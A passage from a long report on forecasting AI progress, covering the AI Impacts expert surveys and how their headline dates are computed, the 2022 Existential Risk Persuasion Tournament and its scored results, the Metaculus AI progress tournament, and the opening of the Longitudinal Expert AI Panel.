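| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 17% | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### Who answered

AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, to take its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2023 it added four more venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's survey as a rerun of the earlier rounds with nearly identical questions.

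The 2024 round used the same six venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at those venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses. It then removed almost a quarter of the responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake. This left 1,580 responses for analysis, from about 8% of the addresses.

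Most individual results come from fewer people than the total number of respondents, because the questionnaire is long and each respondent sees only part of it. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers about 21 months after collecting them, so we can learn little from them about how researchers reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### How a forecast date is made

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, rather than a single headline date such as 2042. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. In the fixed-years framing, the other half see three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that the milestone will arrive within each.

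AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three pairs. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F minimizes (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))². AI Impacts then averages the curves of all N respondents at every year to get F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N. The headline date is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%.

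Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three, and some fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. These represent the respondents' answers more faithfully, but using them hardly changed the combined result.

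The method of combining the curves matters much more. If three respondents give HLMI a 90%, 30% and 15% chance of arriving by 2045, the mean is 45% and the median is 30%. In the survey data, a minority gave high probabilities for early years, so the median starts below the mean. The median overtakes the mean in later years, when most respondents are nearly certain and a few aren't.

Averaging the years respondents gave, instead of their probabilities, would not produce a useful forecast because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In 2023, the median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20, but the mean was 1,310. For full automation, the mean was about 784,000 years.

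Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one forecaster says 10% and a sceptic says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. But the geometric mean of odds fails on this survey because many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value determines the whole result.

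His preferred version takes the median and merges the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast.

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same answers can therefore produce a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski's date for full automation, 2110, also differs slightly from the published 2116. He doesn't present 2073 as the right answer. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He is much surer that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.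 He would rather tell readers "between 2048 and 2103" than give a single date, which hides this disagreement.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts used much the same method in every round, so the change in the forecast date for HLMI is better evidence than the date itself. The date barely moved between the first round in 2016, which gave 2061, and the 2022 round. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059, 37 years ahead, though the paper on the 2023 round gives the 2022 figure as 2060. The date then moved about 13 years earlier in the 2023 round, little more than a year later, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round.

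OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which is the obvious explanation for the jump. The move from two venues to six may have contributed, but it can't explain the further fall in 2024, when the venues stayed the same. The jump is harder to interpret because the forecasts for individual tasks changed much less than the forecast for the final goal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, found that the dates for 32 tasks had moved only about one year earlier on average.

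The dates for full automation are even harder to explain. The date was 56 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2024 round, and more than a century later in 2022. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report calls the reason unclear and suggests that differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap.

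The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski sets out, rule out some of the possible explanations. These are the medians before anyone fitted or combined a curve:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
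| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation appears in the raw medians, so curve fitting cannot be the cause. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities cannot be the cause either, because AI Impacts asked about both milestones in both ways and the gap was large each time. Respondents who named a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of full automation 70 years away. Those who named a probability gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance.

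The question format should make no difference, but it has a large effect of its own. For HLMI, people asked to name a year put the 50% point at 20 years, while people asked to name a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. Adamczewski notes that the fixed-years framing produces later forecasts throughout the survey. Perhaps a question about a 10% or 50% chance leads people to assume that the event will happen, while a question about the next ten years lets them answer zero.

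Respondents may picture different things when they read the two questions, one about tasks and one about jobs. Before the question on full automation, they estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. This probably makes them think about the hardest case, while someone who reads "every task" without that preparation may picture a typical task. Respondents may also think about when employers would really replace people, which is a later stage than the one the question asks about. AI Impacts (2022) asks about machines that "could be built", but a question about jobs easily makes people think of unemployment.

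Both explanations are plausible, and AI Impacts could test the first by giving some respondents the list of jobs before the HLMI question. Until someone runs that experiment, it seems wrong to quote 2042 without 2098, though Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often. The choice matters a great deal for a forecast of fifteen or twenty years, since the answers behind 2042 imply roughly one chance in three over that period and those behind 2098 imply almost none.

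### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of the 2016 forecasts. The table gives the year by which the 2016 respondents saw a 50% chance of AI being able to do each task.

| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | about 2022 | Late: robots were still slower than people in demonstrations in 2024 |
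| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Early: OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs in 2021 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late: no robot could do this by the end of 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Early: GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Early: AI did this in 2025 |

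The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the prediction-scoring site AI Forecast Ledger, records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Later that year, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human had scored 90. The 2016 respondents' forecast was therefore about 25 years too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI was answering mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The 2024 respondents had also forecast when AI would achieve a result of that kind.

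Forecasts for text, code and mathematics were mostly too late, while those for physical tasks were too early. Six of more than thirty tasks are too few to establish a rule, and even a well-calibrated panel's 50% dates should be too late about half the time and too early the other half. But errors of 25 years in one direction and a few years in the other don't look like random error. The pattern also matters for HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones such as laundry. Fast progress in mathematics brings HLMI closer only if robots catch up or AI helps people build better ones.

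Later panels gave very different dates for some of these tasks. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a book good enough to become a New York Times bestseller by 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, which covers a separate survey from 2019, reports 2034, though it gives the 2016 figure as 2059. In the 2023 round the date was before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. It will be difficult to say when AI has managed this, because sales also depend on an author's fame. The 2019 respondents also seemed more optimistic about LEGO than the 2016 respondents, and even the 2016 date proved too early.

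The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents could do both by 2026. In the essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher remarks that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that researchers would confidently say AI won't do soon. If so, lists of tasks like these will be less useful in future rounds.

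### Intelligence explosion and extinction

Some people argue that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents to the 2023 survey read this argument, and just over half thought it had about an even chance or better of being broadly right.

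In 2022, AI Impacts also asked respondents what would happen within 30 years after HLMI. The median estimates were a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions and an 80% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for instance by a factor of ten.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates from the same round. The forecast date for HLMI was 2059, and respondents thought machines would probably be far better than people at every profession 30 years after HLMI, which would be 2089. Yet the combined forecast didn't give full automation a 50% chance until 2164. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the 2023 round "full of contradictions". Part of the reason is that a panel's median answers can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent. But a contradiction this large suggests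 that many respondents hadn't formed a consistent view of the future before they answered.

The most widely quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%; in 2024 they were 10% and 18.3%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also reports a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

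The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of respondents change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 answers across three wordings were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

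Individual answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median answer to a 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI was 10%, twice that of the general question. Logically, the narrower outcome can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Spelling out a cause seems to make the outcome feel more likely. In the separate 2019 survey, which asked about the effects of HLMI, the median probability of an "extremely bad" result such as extinction was 2%.

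Many more researchers worry about harms that would damage a society without ending it. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% gave that rating to dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, to authoritarian control of populations, and to growing inequality. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. Respondents rated how much concern these harms deserve, not how likely they are, so their answers cannot be scored as forecasts.

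Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Among the 2024 respondents, a third thought the future would look best if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another third preferred slower development.

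### Who is missing, and whether researchers can forecast

The most common objection is that 85 to 90% of the people invited don't reply. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic estimated that AI Impacts had paid respondents to the 2023 round $138,000, or about $50 each. The critic suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and offering perhaps $100 each to raise the response rate. That would have cost less only if no more than about 35% replied, but even 1,000 answers from 4,000 invitations would be more convincing than 2,778 from a much larger number.

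Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked the critic how large the bias could be. If only 20% of all researchers would give extinction at least a 10% chance, but the survey reports 40%, worried researchers would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to respond as the others. Someone replied in the same discussion that even a twofold effect would be surprising, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI and gave no hint of extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes the same point about the invitation. It also answers the complaint that only some respondents saw each extinction question, noting that everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about such outcomes and that all four versions gave similar results.

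This defence works fairly well for the extinction figures but less well for the dates. The invitation mentioned progress but not risk, and people who expect rapid progress may be more eager to answer questions about it.

AI Impacts also thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Staff there seem to expect much faster progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. More answers from such people would presumably make the forecast HLMI date earlier. It is less clear that the date would be more accurate, since they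 see unreleased systems but have also chosen to work, and often own shares, in companies that depend on rapid progress.

Academic researchers may instead lean toward later dates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces their wariness of predictions to the "AI winters", when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad reputation. This could help explain why they forecast such late dates for mathematics and writing.

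Morgan's warning that expertise doesn't always bring skill at prediction applies to these surveys too. In its paper on the 2023 round, the AI Impacts team writes that it knows of no unusual forecasting skill among the respondents, and Gizmodo quotes its warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". The team defends the surveys on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology well and that their views are one useful piece of evidence among several. That seems fair, but AI Impacts chooses respondents for their publications rather than their forecasting records, and it pays them the same whatever they answer.

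## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the tournament offered prizes for accuracy and for persuading other people. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, and gave them 172 questions. Thirty-eight of these had answers by mid-2025, so we can compare the two groups on the same AI questions, though only over two or three years.

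### Four months of argument

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments. Teams wrote rationales that summarised their discussions. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead. It asked teams to write explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction.

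Once the outcome of a question about 2024 is known, the organisers can easily check whether an argument made other people's forecasts more accurate, but for a question about 2100 they need a substitute for the actual outcome.

The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups shared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but the groups didn't reach agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

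Some participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted live calls to find the source of disagreements. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end were therefore probably not typical of their fields.

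### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events are poor proxies for long-run ones. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. In this method, organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to another group's median forecast.

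Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why this might produce honest forecasts. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, since anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament always does the serious modelling, their best chance of matching that person is to do it too, and only the 500 million answer remains stable.

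The argument depends on the assumption that people who work hard on a question will reach the same answer. That is reasonable for next month's oil price but much less so for extinction by 2100, which the XPT's two groups debated for months without coming close to agreement.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster wants to submit a number f that is close to the truth, θ, and also close to the average of the other forecasts, f̄. If α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching the others, her best answer is

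f = (α·E[θ] + π·E[f̄]) / (α + π),

where E means her expectation given what she knows. If she believes the others are unbiased, she expects θ and f̄ to be the same, and she does best by reporting what she believes. If she expects the others to be 8 percentage points too low, and the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she lowers her own answer by 6 points.

Using forecasters with good records should reduce this problem, since nobody has much reason to expect them to be biased. Private information is another difficulty, because someone who has read an obscure but important article has reason to ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers also have to watch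 for laziness and for friends on opposite teams who agree on their answers in advance.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for prizes under ordinary scoring against the outcomes, one competed to match a panel of superforecasters under reciprocal scoring, and one had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no incentive. Ordinary scoring did slightly but significantly better on a second measure that used each person's full range of answers.

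This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it makes forecasts about 2100 accurate. The experiment's questions looked less than a month ahead, and its superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy against real outcomes, so the people trying to match them were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes too. On the XPT's questions about 2100, everyone was trying to predict other people's forecasts.

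### Forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress

XPT participants forecast several quantities that drive AI progress. These included spending on computing power for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image-recognition system compared with AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012. Hadshar compared these forecasts with growth rates for spending and algorithms that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2023. The last column of the table shows each rate compounded over fifteen years.

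| Quantity | Source | Growth per year | Growth in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 2.5- to 4.8-fold |
| | Experts | 5.7–19.5% | 2.3- to 14-fold |
| | Epoch | 34–91.4% | 81- to 17,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Superforecasters | 23–58% | 22- to 1,000-fold |
| | Experts | 41–70% | 180- to 2,800-fold |
| | Epoch | 62–350% | 1,400- to 5.6 billion-fold |

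The two quantities multiply, because better algorithms get more out of each dollar of computing. If both grow at the fastest rates in the superforecasters' ranges, the combined gain after fifteen years is about 4,800-fold. At the slowest rates in Epoch's ranges, it is about 114,000-fold, so the two combined ranges do not overlap. Hadshar's post also gives a higher version of Epoch's range for algorithms, which would widen the gap.

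The ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch gives 80% intervals, while Hadshar calculated the XPT ranges from the medians of the participants' 5th and 95th percentiles. The XPT spending rates also cover 2024 to 2050, a period long enough for growth to slow substantially. Epoch's rates extend past trends, and its staff did not present them as their overall view. The fastest of these rates is unlikely to last, because it would raise the cost of a $60 million training run to about a trillion dollars in fifteen years.

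But the participants' forecasts proved too low almost immediately. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch put the figure for 2023 at $60 million. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that the forecast was wrong within a year of the tournament. If spending grew by 11% a year from $35 million, it would reach about $65 million in 2030. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI expects the largest models of that year to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. That probably includes the cost of building data centres, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. In *Our latest work* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. That spending covers the whole company rather than one training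 run, but it is growing faster than the top of Epoch's 2023 range.

The teams gave several reasons for expecting so little growth. Some observed that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. One team extended an older trend and found that the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost at least $200 million. GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million, so the trend seemed to have broken already. Others mentioned budget cuts at Meta and Google, or a shortage of text to train on. One team suggested that companies might be "about to come to their senses and stop spending so much money".

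Several teams also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold spending down. That follows only if developers want a fixed amount of AI capability. If they want as much as they can get, they have a reason to spend more when each dollar buys more computing.

The teams mostly forecast that algorithmic efficiency would grow more slowly than it had in the past. It had risen 44-fold in the seven years to 2019, or about 72% a year, which is just above the top of the experts' range of forecasts and well above the top of the superforecasters'. One team thought such a rate very hard to sustain and expected it to fall back towards the average. Another said that stagnation and further exponential growth seemed equally plausible. Some participants used outdated data to forecast the price of computing and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available.

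Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy depend heavily on these rates. Epoch built a model that turns the rates into a date, and its median was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The growth of spending made the biggest difference.

The superforecasters thought even 2065 was much too early. With their inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly after the tournament, their median was 3.75%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They probably wouldn't have accepted the model's other assumptions either. But their answers are also not fully consistent, since their median chance of such growth by 2100 was 3% in the same survey, lower than their figure for 2070.

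### The first 38 results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had come due. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

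| Observed result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. A forecast of 50% for each event would have scored 0.25.

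The same improvement in large language models lay behind all four failures, so a person who misjudged it would miss on every row. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be badly surprised, and four linked surprises count for little more than one. But the spending forecasts make bad luck a less convincing explanation, because they erred in the same direction and participants had written down their reasoning.

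By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

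In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was not. The experts' better results on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, perhaps as much as from any special knowledge of language models, but six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

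The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%.

However, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would score well on such questions but be useless for forecasting AI. The success of trend extrapolation is harder to dismiss, because models fitted to past trends also did better than experts in the study of energy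 costs by Meng and colleagues, and the XPT teams' forecasts of training budgets were too low largely because they thought growth had stopped or soon would.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolation. Taking the median helps by cancelling errors in opposite directions. If one person forecasts a hydrogen price of $3 and another forecasts $12, the midpoint will be closer to an actual price of $7.50 than either forecast. The median can't help much when nearly everybody errs in the same direction, as they did on AI.

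### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

An earlier tournament also tested short-range forecasts of AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make forecasts, and offered prize money. The questions ran from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, using the site's combined forecast at the moment each question closed.

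Prieto found no bias towards faster or slower progress across all the questions together, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, as the XPT participants did, and overestimated both growth in computing power and the number of papers published. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

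Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects outside the laboratory lag behind. One of the computing questions tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. The overestimate of computing power doesn't contradict the XPT's underestimate of training budgets, because the questions measured different things. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

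The forecasts were only a little better than chance. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability a forecast places near the true value, and zero for one that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site that ask for a quantity, and about 30% scored below zero. When forecasters overestimated progress, they usually missed by a wide margin, with the true value more often below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on an earlier, smaller set of AI questions, so perhaps AI is not always this hard to forecast, or the choice of forecasters matters.

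Prieto found that accuracy did not fall as the forecast period grew longer, but mostly compared questions of less than a year with questions of about two years. A slightly wrong doubling time has little effect over periods that short, so the finding is only limited evidence that long-range forecasts are accurate.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that its early questions would show whose views of the distant future deserve more trust. If the most accurate participants had nearly all agreed that extinction was likely, or that it was unlikely, that would have been some reason to side with them. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

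The short-run results therefore don't settle the argument about extinction. Superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, so a reader can't dismiss the experts' 6% by assuming that superforecasters are better forecasters. The superforecasters' worse results on AI benchmarks don't justify dismissing their 1% either, because people with accurate short-run forecasts gave both high and low estimates of the risk.

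The XPT's results do not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs, and nobody knows yet how accurate those beliefs are. Tetlock and colleagues could compare short-run with long-run accuracy in their study of borders and nuclear weapons because twenty-five years had passed. The same comparison will not be possible for the XPT until the middle of the century.

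A weak link could also have gone unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions on subjects from bioweapons to solar power measure a person's skill only roughly, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, the margin of error is also about 0.15, so a correlation of that size could easily be indistinguishable from zero.

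A more basic problem with using these questions to choose between the two sides is that participants agreed far more about near-term AI than about AI risk, as the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people give the same forecast for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. Questions that come due soon and on which the two sides disagree would help, but the XPT had few of them.

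Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the stubbornness had a psychological cause. If participants had weighed the evidence evenly, four months of argument should have brought their views closer together. Instead, they may have looked for support for what they already thought, and felt freer to do so because no outcome could embarrass them for decades. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

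In the 2023 results, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Under reciprocal scoring, this would count in favour of the lower estimates. But it would be a poor reason to believe them if people assume that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, those who do the same will then predict the others' forecasts well without knowing any more about the future.

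The form of the question may matter more than any of this. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, and the estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 1% and 6%.

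The misses on computing are more useful evidence, at least about AI. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter gives the superforecasters' dates little weight because they predate ChatGPT, the forecasts of computing were very wrong, and superforecasters earned the title by predicting near-term politics. The second reason seems the strongest. An overall accuracy score combines unrelated subjects, such as bioweapons and hydrogen, but someone who expects training budgets to grow by 10% a year has a specific reason to expect advanced AI late, and that reason has turned out to be wrong. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined judge. The AI experts' median was 2046, though only nine of them answered.

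The next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. Others cover the share of people in work, American spending on computing research, and the price of green hydrogen. The institute can then check whether the people who did well on the questions for 2024 also do well over eight years.

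## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts made in 2025 for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute began its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. LEAP's experts all work on AI or study its effects, unlike many of the experts in the institute's 2022 tournament. The institute asks the same people some of the same questions again, so it can track how each person's answers change, which is mostly impossible with the AI Impacts surveys. Several questions are about 2040, fifteen years after the first survey.

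### Who is on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They included 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they looked for highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Twelve of the experts had appeared on Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

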